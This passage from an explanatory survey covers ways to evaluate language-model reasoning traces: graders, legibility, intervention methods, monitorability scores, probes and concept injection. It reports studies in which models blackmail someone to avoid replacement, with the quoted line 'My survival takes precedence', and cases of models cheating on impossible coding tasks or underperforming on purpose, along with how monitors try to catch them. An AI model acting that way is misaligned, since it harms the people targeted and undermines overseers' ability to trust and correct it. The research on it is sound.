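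The grader, GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the trace and the correct answer. It scored the trace from 1 to 5 on each of faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality, and the final score is the average, rescaled to 0–100. "Faithfulness" here means that the text is consistent and takes no hidden shortcuts. The term usually means that the text reflects the process that produced the answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Filtered Reasoning Score |
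|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 68.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 68.9% | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 68.2% | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.9% | 79.9 |

Phi-4-Reasoning and the larger DeepSeek model are almost equally accurate but differ by nearly 19 points in reasoning quality. Phi-4-Reasoning's confident traces often contained a short correct solution followed by pointless repetition, which raised the model's confidence because repeated text is easy to predict. Phi-4-Reasoning's low score is therefore a good reason not to choose its answers by confidence, but it doesn't mean that the model solved the problems badly.

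The grader's scores for faithfulness, coherence and utility correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.98, so in effect it graded logic three times and factuality separately. Seeing the correct answer may also have made it lenient towards reasoning that reached that answer by luck. Pathak and colleagues compared its grades with those of ten people on 500 samples and found them within one point of each other 78% of the time. That is a loose standard on a five-point scale, since two people grading at random would be that close 52% of the time. The rank correlation of 0.73 is more reassuring.

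A process reward model also scored the same traces. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the grader's across all traces, but 0.78 among the confident traces. Two reasonable methods of grading content can therefore agree very little about ordinary traces.

### Proof checking

A computer can check whether a proof is valid, without relying on anyone's opinion, if the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean. Every step must follow from definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, and a small program verifies that it does. A model can write its reasoning in such a language directly, or another model can translate it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) covers several systems that translate ordinary proofs, and describes human grades as hard to avoid where no translation exists.

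The 16/64 trace shows how much depends on the translation. If the translator turns it into the statement 16/64 = 1/4, the checker will accept it, because the statement is true. The invalid step has disappeared. To catch it, the translator has to write out the rule that the model relied on:

for all nonzero digits a, b and c: (10a + b) / (10b + c) = a / c

No proof of this rule can pass a formal check, because with a = 1, b = 6 and c = 3 the rule gives 16/63 = 1/3, which is false. But a translator that repairs a flawed proof while translating it will make bad reasoning look valid, so someone still has to compare the formal version with the original.

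A proof checker also judges nothing except validity, so it will accept a hundred true statements that have no bearing on the problem.

### Whether a reader can follow

A trace can contain all the right steps and still be too difficult for a particular reader to learn from. A trace with familiar wording can also contain a wrong step. *Beyond the Answer* (2026), which is about training small models on larger models' reasoning, separates what a trace contains from how easily the reader can learn from it.

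Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured this second property with 84,396 traces from 12 open models. They took traces that ended in a correct answer and gave a weaker model the first 2% of the steps, then 4%, and so on up to the whole trace. Each time, the weaker model had to finish the problem. The legibility score is the weaker model's average accuracy over all these lengths. A trace that omits essential steps gets a low score because the weaker model cannot fill the gaps.

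Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest for legibility. Their most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, was right 81% of the time and came eleventh of twelve for legibility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, third and fourth for accuracy at about 70%, came first and third for legibility. The reported correlation between accuracy and legibility is −0.39, but it is only about −0.17 when calculated from the twelve models' overall ranks, which could easily be chance. The results are good evidence that an accurate model can be hard to follow, but they only weakly suggest that accuracy is the cause.

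Length explains part of the ranking, since longer traces tended to be more legible and GPT-OSS-120B writes short ones. But the ranking stayed similar when the researchers adjusted for length, and when they used only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared.

Legible reasoning can help a weaker model check a stronger one. On mathematics problems, weak judges raised fewer false alarms about the more legible models. A small judge reached an F1 of 0.80 in detecting Kimi-K2's naturally occurring mistakes, compared with 0.47 for GPT-OSS-120B's. On graduate-level science questions, legibility gave no advantage, probably because the judge did not know the facts it had to check. The researchers did not test human readers, who might find a long, repetitive trace harder to follow than a weak model does.

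### Useful thoughts that make poor arguments

Most of these methods assume that a good thought looks like a good argument. This is reasonable for a proof that someone else will read. Hard2Verify, for example, prompted models to write exam-style proofs and left their earlier thinking out of the test. A private thought only has to improve the next decision and doesn't need to convince a reader.

A model might strike out the sixes, test whether the rule is general by trying it on 16/63, see that it fails, and then divide both numbers by 16. This is better thinking than the three-line trace, because the model finds the mistake and ends with a method that works for other fractions. But a judge looking for the first error will stop at the second line in both traces and mark them equally wrong. Lee and Hockenmaier acknowledge that existing methods give low validity and utility scores to a wrong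 step that the model then corrects, because they were not designed for traces with hesitation and backtracking.

Exploration is hard to grade in hindsight. A guess with a one-in-five chance of saving 5,000 tokens is worth 500 tokens of testing, but a judge who sees only the failures will call them unnecessary branches. ME² handles this better than the other methods. Its micro-level judgement covers only the main path, so mistakes on abandoned branches don't count against the thought at that level. But its macro-level judgement still includes whether each branch was needed, which depends on the information available to the model when the branch began.

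Terse notes can be useful even when they look incoherent. "9 × 62 = 558" comes with no justification or explanation, but it is all a model needs to finish a multiplication. GPT-6 Astra's dense notes during the ARC-AGI-3 games might puzzle someone who had not seen the games, but they preserved what Astra needed for its next move. Coherence depends on what the reader can fill in, and the reader of a thought is usually the model that wrote it. A judge that needs every step spelled out will therefore underrate terse thoughts.

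These objections apply more to some of the four criteria than to others. Relying on a false statement or misreading the question is bad in any kind of thought. Judging validity and groundedness is therefore safer than judging style, provided the judge can distinguish a statement the model relies on from one it is only trying out.

### How to test a judge

Human labels are the usual standard, but people often disagree. For ProcessBench, three experts labeled each solution, and more joined if those three did not agree. On flawed solutions to the hardest problems, the first three agreed only 47.8% of the time. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three out of five experts agreed. The remaining labels are more reliable, but a judge's score on them doesn't measure how well it evaluates steps that experts disagree about.

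A judge that passes such a test may then grade very different material. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), a judge named the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions from ProcessBench and came within one step in 94. Those solutions came from the two easier sets of problems, so the result supports using the judge on problems of that level but gives little support for using it on harder ones.

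In fields without labelled reasoning, researchers can plant the errors themselves. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) inserts known errors into valid reasoning traces about software security flaws and counts how many the judge detects. The method takes little work and is exact, but Pandit and colleagues warn that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. In line with this warning, Roytburg and colleagues found that a small judge checking GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics reached an F1 of 0.83 on planted errors but only 0.47 on natural ones.

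Even an accurate judge can raise many false alarms if flawed reasoning is rare. Suppose 10% of traces are flawed, and a judge flags 85% of those but also 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 traces, it will flag 85 flawed and 90 sound ones, so more than half of its flags will be wrong.

The main evidence for TRACE is that its scores correlate with accuracy, which is a weak test for a different reason. We read a thought to learn something the answer does not reveal, but a score that simply tracked whether the answer was right would pass this test perfectly. It would also give a high rating to cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. Solutions with a right answer and a wrong step are a better test. ProcessBench contains 521 of them, and a judge's accuracy on those alone would show whether it can detect bad reasoning when the final answer is correct.

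## Judging a thought by its effects

A judge who reads "70 × 62 = 4340" can confirm that the line is correct but cannot tell whether the model used it. Researchers can test this by changing 4340 to 4350. A model that relies on the line should then answer 4908 instead of 4898. In this kind of experiment, called an intervention, they change or remove part of a thought, keep everything else the same and compare the decisions that follow.

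### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the chain of thought of a 175-billion-parameter model in several ways as it answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the chain off after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left. In another, they had a second model put a mistake into one sentence and let the original model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%.

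The table shows roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the position of the cut or mistake, for five of the eight sets.

| Questions | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy gained from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | +15.3 points |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | +1.0 |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | +3.8 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | −4.7 |
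| Easy science (ARC) | 2% | 7% | +0.8 |

The model's answers depended heavily on its chain of thought for algebra questions but mostly did not for easy science questions. A thought can also change many answers without improving them on average, as happened on the logic questions.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. If someone deletes "558 + 4340 = 4898" and the model still answers 4898, it may have added the two remaining numbers without writing the sum, in which case it still needed the first two lines. If someone inserts a mistake, the model may correct it, which takes close attention to the text. Changed answers are ambiguous too, because the model wrote new steps after each mistake, and new steps can sometimes lead to a different answer even when they follow a correct sentence.

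Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the chain without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task, so the exact wording contributed little. On seven of the eight sets, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the large one did. Lanham and colleagues describe the large model's reasoning as less faithful, but a simpler explanation is that it could answer more of these questions without written steps. They acknowledge that they had no independent record of the model's real reasoning to check their results against.

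### Scoring a step by its continuations

Another method measures whether a step makes success more likely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, had a model complete a solution several times from a given step, and a program checked the final answers:

value of a step = continuations that reach the correct answer / all continuations

Suppose six of eight continuations succeed after the line "9 × 62 = 558", but only one of eight succeeds after the model adds the wrong line "70 × 62 = 4240". The value falls from 0.75 to 0.125, so the wrong line reduced the chance of success by 62.5 percentage points. The same subtraction gives the benefit of a useful line, which an evaluator can compare with the number of tokens the line uses.

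Wang and colleagues also tried a cruder label that counts a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds. In the example, this label would mark the wrong line as good because one continuation recovered from it. They labelled 160 steps by hand and found that the crude label matched theirs 86% of the time with four continuations, but less often with more, because extra continuations make it more likely that one will recover from a wrong step by chance. If each continuation has a 1/8 probability of recovering, at least one will recover 41% of the time with four continuations and 88% of the time with sixteen. Using the share of continuations that succeed avoids this problem, and it came closer to the human labels as the number of continuations grew.

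These values are useful for choosing among solutions. Wang and colleagues trained a process reward model on the crude labels and used it to pick one of 256 solutions to each school mathematics problem. When one 67-billion-parameter model generated the solutions, the pick was correct 93.3% of the time, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote.

Sampling from every step takes a lot of compute. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a faster way to find the first error, starting with sampling from the middle of the solution. If no continuation succeeds, the error is probably in the first half; otherwise the search moves to the second half. Repeating this on the remaining steps takes about six rounds of sampling for a 64-step solution, instead of 64.

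The value of a step also depends on the model that completes it. A strong model may recover from almost any mistake, which makes every step look good, and a weak one may fail even after a perfect start. The method also needs a known correct answer. As with any measure of utility, an invalid step that happens to give the right answer would score well, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

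### Replacing one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much a sentence of reasoning changes the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They kept the text up to and including the sentence and let the model finish 100 times. Then they removed the sentence and let the model write something else in its place and finish, again 100 times.

Suppose that 80 of 100 continuations reach an answer when the sentence stays, and 30 of 100 reach it when a sentence with a different meaning takes its place. The sentence raises the chance of that answer by 50 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100) = 0.061, so the 95% interval runs from about 38 to 62 points. A hundred continuations per condition are enough to detect an effect this large, but would often miss a five-point effect.

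Bogdan and colleagues measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two whole distributions of answers. If p is the distribution with the sentence and p′ the distribution without it, then

importance = sum over answers of p′ × ln(p′ / p)

With all other answers grouped as one, this is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. A sentence with no effect scores zero. The score does not show whether a sentence made the correct answer more or less likely, so a sentence that lowered its chance from 70% to 20% would also score 0.58.

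The replacements need checking because a model that restarts from the same point often writes the same thing in other words. If 40 of 100 replacements were paraphrases that led to the answer 80% of the time, as the original did, and the other 60 led to it 30% of the time, the overall rate would be 50%. The original sentence would then seem to raise the rate by 30 points instead of 50. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compared sentences by meaning and kept only the replacements that differed enough from the original.

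The researchers applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems, using one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The sentences that mattered most stated a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step. Calculations mattered less. When they instead forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, as in the truncation test, calculations seemed to matter most. This makes sense because once a chain of thought includes a plan to convert a number to decimal, almost every continuation carries out the conversion, so replacing one line of the calculation changes little.

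In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first headed for 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal instead. The chance of a correct answer had been falling for several sentences, and it rose sharply after this decision. The conversion gave 419,430, and from there the model reached 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately after the thirteenth sentence doesn't show how important the decision was, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

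Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including everything it leads the model to write later. Bogdan and colleagues isolated direct effects by preventing the model from attending to one sentence and measuring how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The two methods' results correlated only modestly, averaging 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, but blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that never arises in normal use.

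### Ideas that return and ideas with a backup

A model can restate an idea after someone removes the sentence that expressed it, so testing the sentence this way can understate the idea's value. In a hypothetical example, 80% of continuations with the sentence reach the answer and 30% of those without it do, so the sentence seems to be worth 50 points. But 30 of the 100 continuations without the sentence bring the idea back later, and 24 of those reach the answer. Only six of the other 70 do, or about 9%. Compared with that 9%, the idea is worth about 71 points.

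*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) handles this by removing an idea each time it returns and counting the removals needed until it stays away. It then measures importance using only the continuations in which the idea never reappears. This is an improvement, but those continuations may differ in other ways too. For example, a model may not have returned to the idea because it had already found a different route.

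Macar and colleagues used the method on a test in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. For each of four open models, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. Some contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These were easy to remove permanently, and removing them hardly affected the decision, with an importance of 0.001 to 0.003 (the example above scored 0.58). Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. They conclude that self-preservation does not meaningfully drive the blackmail. The evidence supports the narrower claim that writing sentences about self-preservation does not drive it. Whatever led the model to write about its survival could still influence the decision through the hidden state after those sentences are removed.

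The same study raises doubts about tests that insert text the model did not write. The researchers added sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, either written by hand or taken from other chains of thought. These hardly changed the rate of blackmail, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. When the researchers instead sampled from the model until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning at that point, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped completely. Lanham and colleagues' test with inserted mistakes may therefore understate how much a model relies on its own text.

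Backup calculations are a separate problem. A model might calculate 62 × 79 as 4340 + 558 and then again as 4960 − 62. Suppose it answers correctly 95% of the time if the text contains at least one of these calculations, and 10% of the time if it contains neither.

| Calculations kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Both | 95% |
| Only 4340 + 558 | 95% |
| Only 4960 − 62 | 95% |
| Neither | 10% |

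Removing either calculation alone has no effect, so a test that removes one at a time would give each a score of zero, although together they are worth 85 points. The test makes the opposite error when an answer needs two lines. Removing either one lowers the result by the full 85 points, so the two scores add up to 170.

A fairer method is the Shapley value, from game theory. It adds the parts in every possible order and averages what each part contributes. Each calculation in the table gets 42.5 points, because it adds 85 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. But a chain of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*, has about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, so researchers can only sample a few of them or remove whole groups of related sentences. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully deal with answers that have several sufficient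 causes.

An influence can also be spread across so many sentences that no single one shows it. Macar and colleagues took chains of thought that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned it. They moved the first few sentences of each into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

### What a thought tells another reader

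A thought that helped one model may be useless to another. Roytburg and colleagues score a chain's legibility by the average accuracy of weaker models that continue from parts of it. A chain can score high simply because the answer appears in its first line. An earlier version of their paper, *Measuring Reasoning Trace Legibility* (2026), therefore also records the point at which the weaker model first succeeds and uses entropy to measure how evenly these points are spread. If chains are divided into ten equal portions, the entropy is zero when success always first comes at the same point and ln 10 = 2.3 when it is equally likely to come at any of the ten.

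In that version, the least accurate of twelve models came first for average help and last for evenness. Early answers may partly explain this. The researchers also used only problems that the stronger model had solved, and a less accurate model mostly solves easy problems, which the weaker model might solve with little help. Subtracting the weaker model's accuracy without any chain of thought would help correct for this. Rankings also depended on the weak model and the subject. One weak model's ranking correlated at 0.55 with another's, and rankings for mathematics, science and word puzzles correlated at only 0.17 on average.

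Mutual information measures how much a thought reveals about the output, without depending on a particular reader. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, estimate it by having a model answer the same question 16 times. For each answer, they calculate

information = ln P(answer | its own thought) − ln (average of P(answer | thought) over all 16 thoughts)

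Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.8 after four of the 16 thoughts, including the one that led to it, and 0.1 after the other twelve. The average is 0.275, so the thought that led to the answer carries ln(0.8 / 0.275) = 1.07 nats of information, or about 1.5 bits.

If all 16 thoughts made the answer equally likely, the score would be zero. This could easily happen with 62 × 79, where a good model writes working that leads to 4898 every time. The score would be zero even though the model might be unable to answer without its working, because the score compares thoughts only with each other and not with having no thought at all. The score can also be high for a thought that has no effect on the answer. Anwar and colleagues point out that a chain of thought has positive mutual information with the output even if it only explains an answer the model had already reached, or quotes parts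 of it.

A reader usually wants to know one particular thing about the output, such as whether a program contains a security flaw. A thought might reveal which programming language the model will use and nothing about the flaw. Anwar and colleagues prove that for an ideal reader, seeing the thought as well as the question improves the accuracy of such a prediction by at most

√(2 × information that the thought carries about the property)

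With 0.02 units of information about the flaw, the improvement cannot exceed √0.04, or 20 percentage points. A real reader may gain less.

### OpenAI's monitorability score

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, measure how well a reader, usually another language model called a monitor, can predict a given property of a model's behavior. Their score is

true positive rate × true negative rate

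If a monitor flags 80% of the cases that have the property and passes 90% of those that don't, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because its true negative rate is zero, and one that flags cases by tossing a coin scores 0.25.

F1, the measure that ProcessBench and many other tests use, would make models hard to compare here because it depends on how common the property is. For the same monitor, the standard version of F1 is 0.84 if half of the cases have the property and 0.43 if only 5% do. The product is 0.72 either way, but it doesn't show which kind of error the monitor makes. A monitor that catches 90% of the cases with the property and passes 80% of the others also scores 0.72.

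OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of three types. In an outcome test, the property a monitor looks for is visible in the result. For example, if a model passes the tests for an impossible programming task, it must have cheated, and the monitor has to find signs of this in the chain of thought. A process test uses problems that have only a few known solutions. One problem gives a muon's lifetime and the distance it travels and asks for its speed, which requires one of three methods based on the theory of relativity. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should be able to find one of those methods in the chain of thought. An intervention test adds something to the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether it influenced the answer.

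In intervention tests, nobody knows which individual answers the hint caused. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model without a hint guesses among four options, so it picks the option the hint would point to 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so it picks that option 85% of the time. The hint caused 0.80/0.85 = 94% of those choices, but an evaluator who sees only the two totals can be sure of just (0.85 − 0.25)/0.85 = 71%. A monitor gets the full sensitivity score once it flags 71% of the choices, so it can miss about a quarter of the real cases without lowering its score. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that the definition also excludes cases where an intervention affects the reasoning but does not change the outcome.

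The score needs to account for false alarms. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models with recurrent depth, uses a version of the score that measures only sensitivity, so a monitor that flags everything gets a perfect score.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors did much better when they saw only the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and answers, and that longer chains were generally easier to monitor. However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks, so a longer thought on a harder problem is not necessarily clearer.

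Chance can distort the score. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's researchers explain that if an intervention has no real effect, about half of the questions will seem to show a positive one. In one test, the score for deliberate underperformance appeared to fall late in training. By then the model had almost stopped underperforming on purpose, and the score penalized the monitor for failing to find intent behind ordinary mistakes. The researchers now use 60% of the samples to choose questions with a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses the same split.

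A chain of thought can score well even if it is incomplete or did not cause the model's behavior. A model doing long multiplication can leave out 2 × 2 = 4, and any competent monitor will still follow it. A chain of thought that only states a decision the model has already made in its hidden state can also score perfectly, because the statement predicts the behavior. The score therefore measures how useful a thought is to an observer. Measuring how useful it was to the model requires interventions.

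### Probes and attribution graphs

Nobody can read a latent thought directly, so researchers first have to find its content. One tool for this is a probe, such as the small network that Wu and colleagues trained to read BAGEL's position in a maze. To find out whether a model multiplying two numbers has registered that it must carry, they could fit

P(carry) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

where h is the hidden state and training sets the weights w and the constant b. In a model of QwQ-32B's size, h contains 5,120 numbers. A probe with that many weights can usually fit any set of up to 5,121 examples perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels at random. Only its accuracy on new examples is evidence that the information is there.

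To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its hidden state, researchers can move the hidden state in the direction the probe associates with "no carry" and see whether the answer changes to what it would be without the carry. A failed probe does little to show that the information is absent, because the model may store it in a form the probe is too simple to read.

A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for. Researchers can use attribution graphs to discover the steps in a computation. To build these graphs, they first train a more interpretable replacement for parts of the model, made of features that each respond to something recognizable, such as a word or a range of numbers. They then trace which active features increased or decreased others on one prompt, and which led to the output.

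In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. The model had chosen a rhyme in advance and written towards it. Its plan had content and an effect, but the text showed no sign of the plan until the last word. The example of adding 36 and 59, where the model's explanation differed from the method it had used, comes from the same project.

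The replacement only approximates the original model, so researchers have to confirm what a graph suggests by intervening on the model itself. The graphs also leave out how the model computes which earlier tokens to attend to. The Anthropic researchers said they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Concept injection

If a model could accurately report its hidden states, researchers could simply ask. To test this, they need to know what is in the hidden state, and they can be sure of that if they put it there. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this concept injection. The researcher records the hidden state for text that involves a concept, subtracts the state for neutral text, and adds the difference v to the model's state during another conversation:

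h′ = h + α × v

where α sets the strength. The researcher then asks the model whether it notices an injected thought and what the thought is about.

In one trial, Lindsey took the difference between Claude Opus 4.1's activations on text in capital letters and on ordinary text, and injected it into the model. The model reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before the injection had affected any of its visible text, so it could not have inferred the thought from its own answer. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that models may invent the other details they give, such as how the thought feels.

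Another experiment tested whether a model refers to its earlier hidden states without being asked to look for an injection. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as Opus 4.1's reply, and the model then called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states before that reply, the model changed its judgment and accepted the word as intentional.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection test on two large open models with 821 concepts. The percentages below are for the best layer in each case and count only coherent answers.

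| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models detected a change far more often than they identified the injected concept. Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If Qwen had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess its content. Some guesses may be correct because the injection itself makes the model more likely to say the word. In line with this, Qwen named the concept much less often when the injection stopped before the answer began.

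The false-alarm figures are less reassuring than they look. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would have no false alarms in 30 trials about 6% of the time. An injection can also make a model more inclined to answer yes, and trials without an injection can't detect this effect. Lederman and Mahowald therefore asked other questions during injections. At one of the settings where detection worked well, Qwen answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At the layers where those two rates differed clearly, it still reported its own injections more often than it gave any of these false answers, so some of the detection was real.
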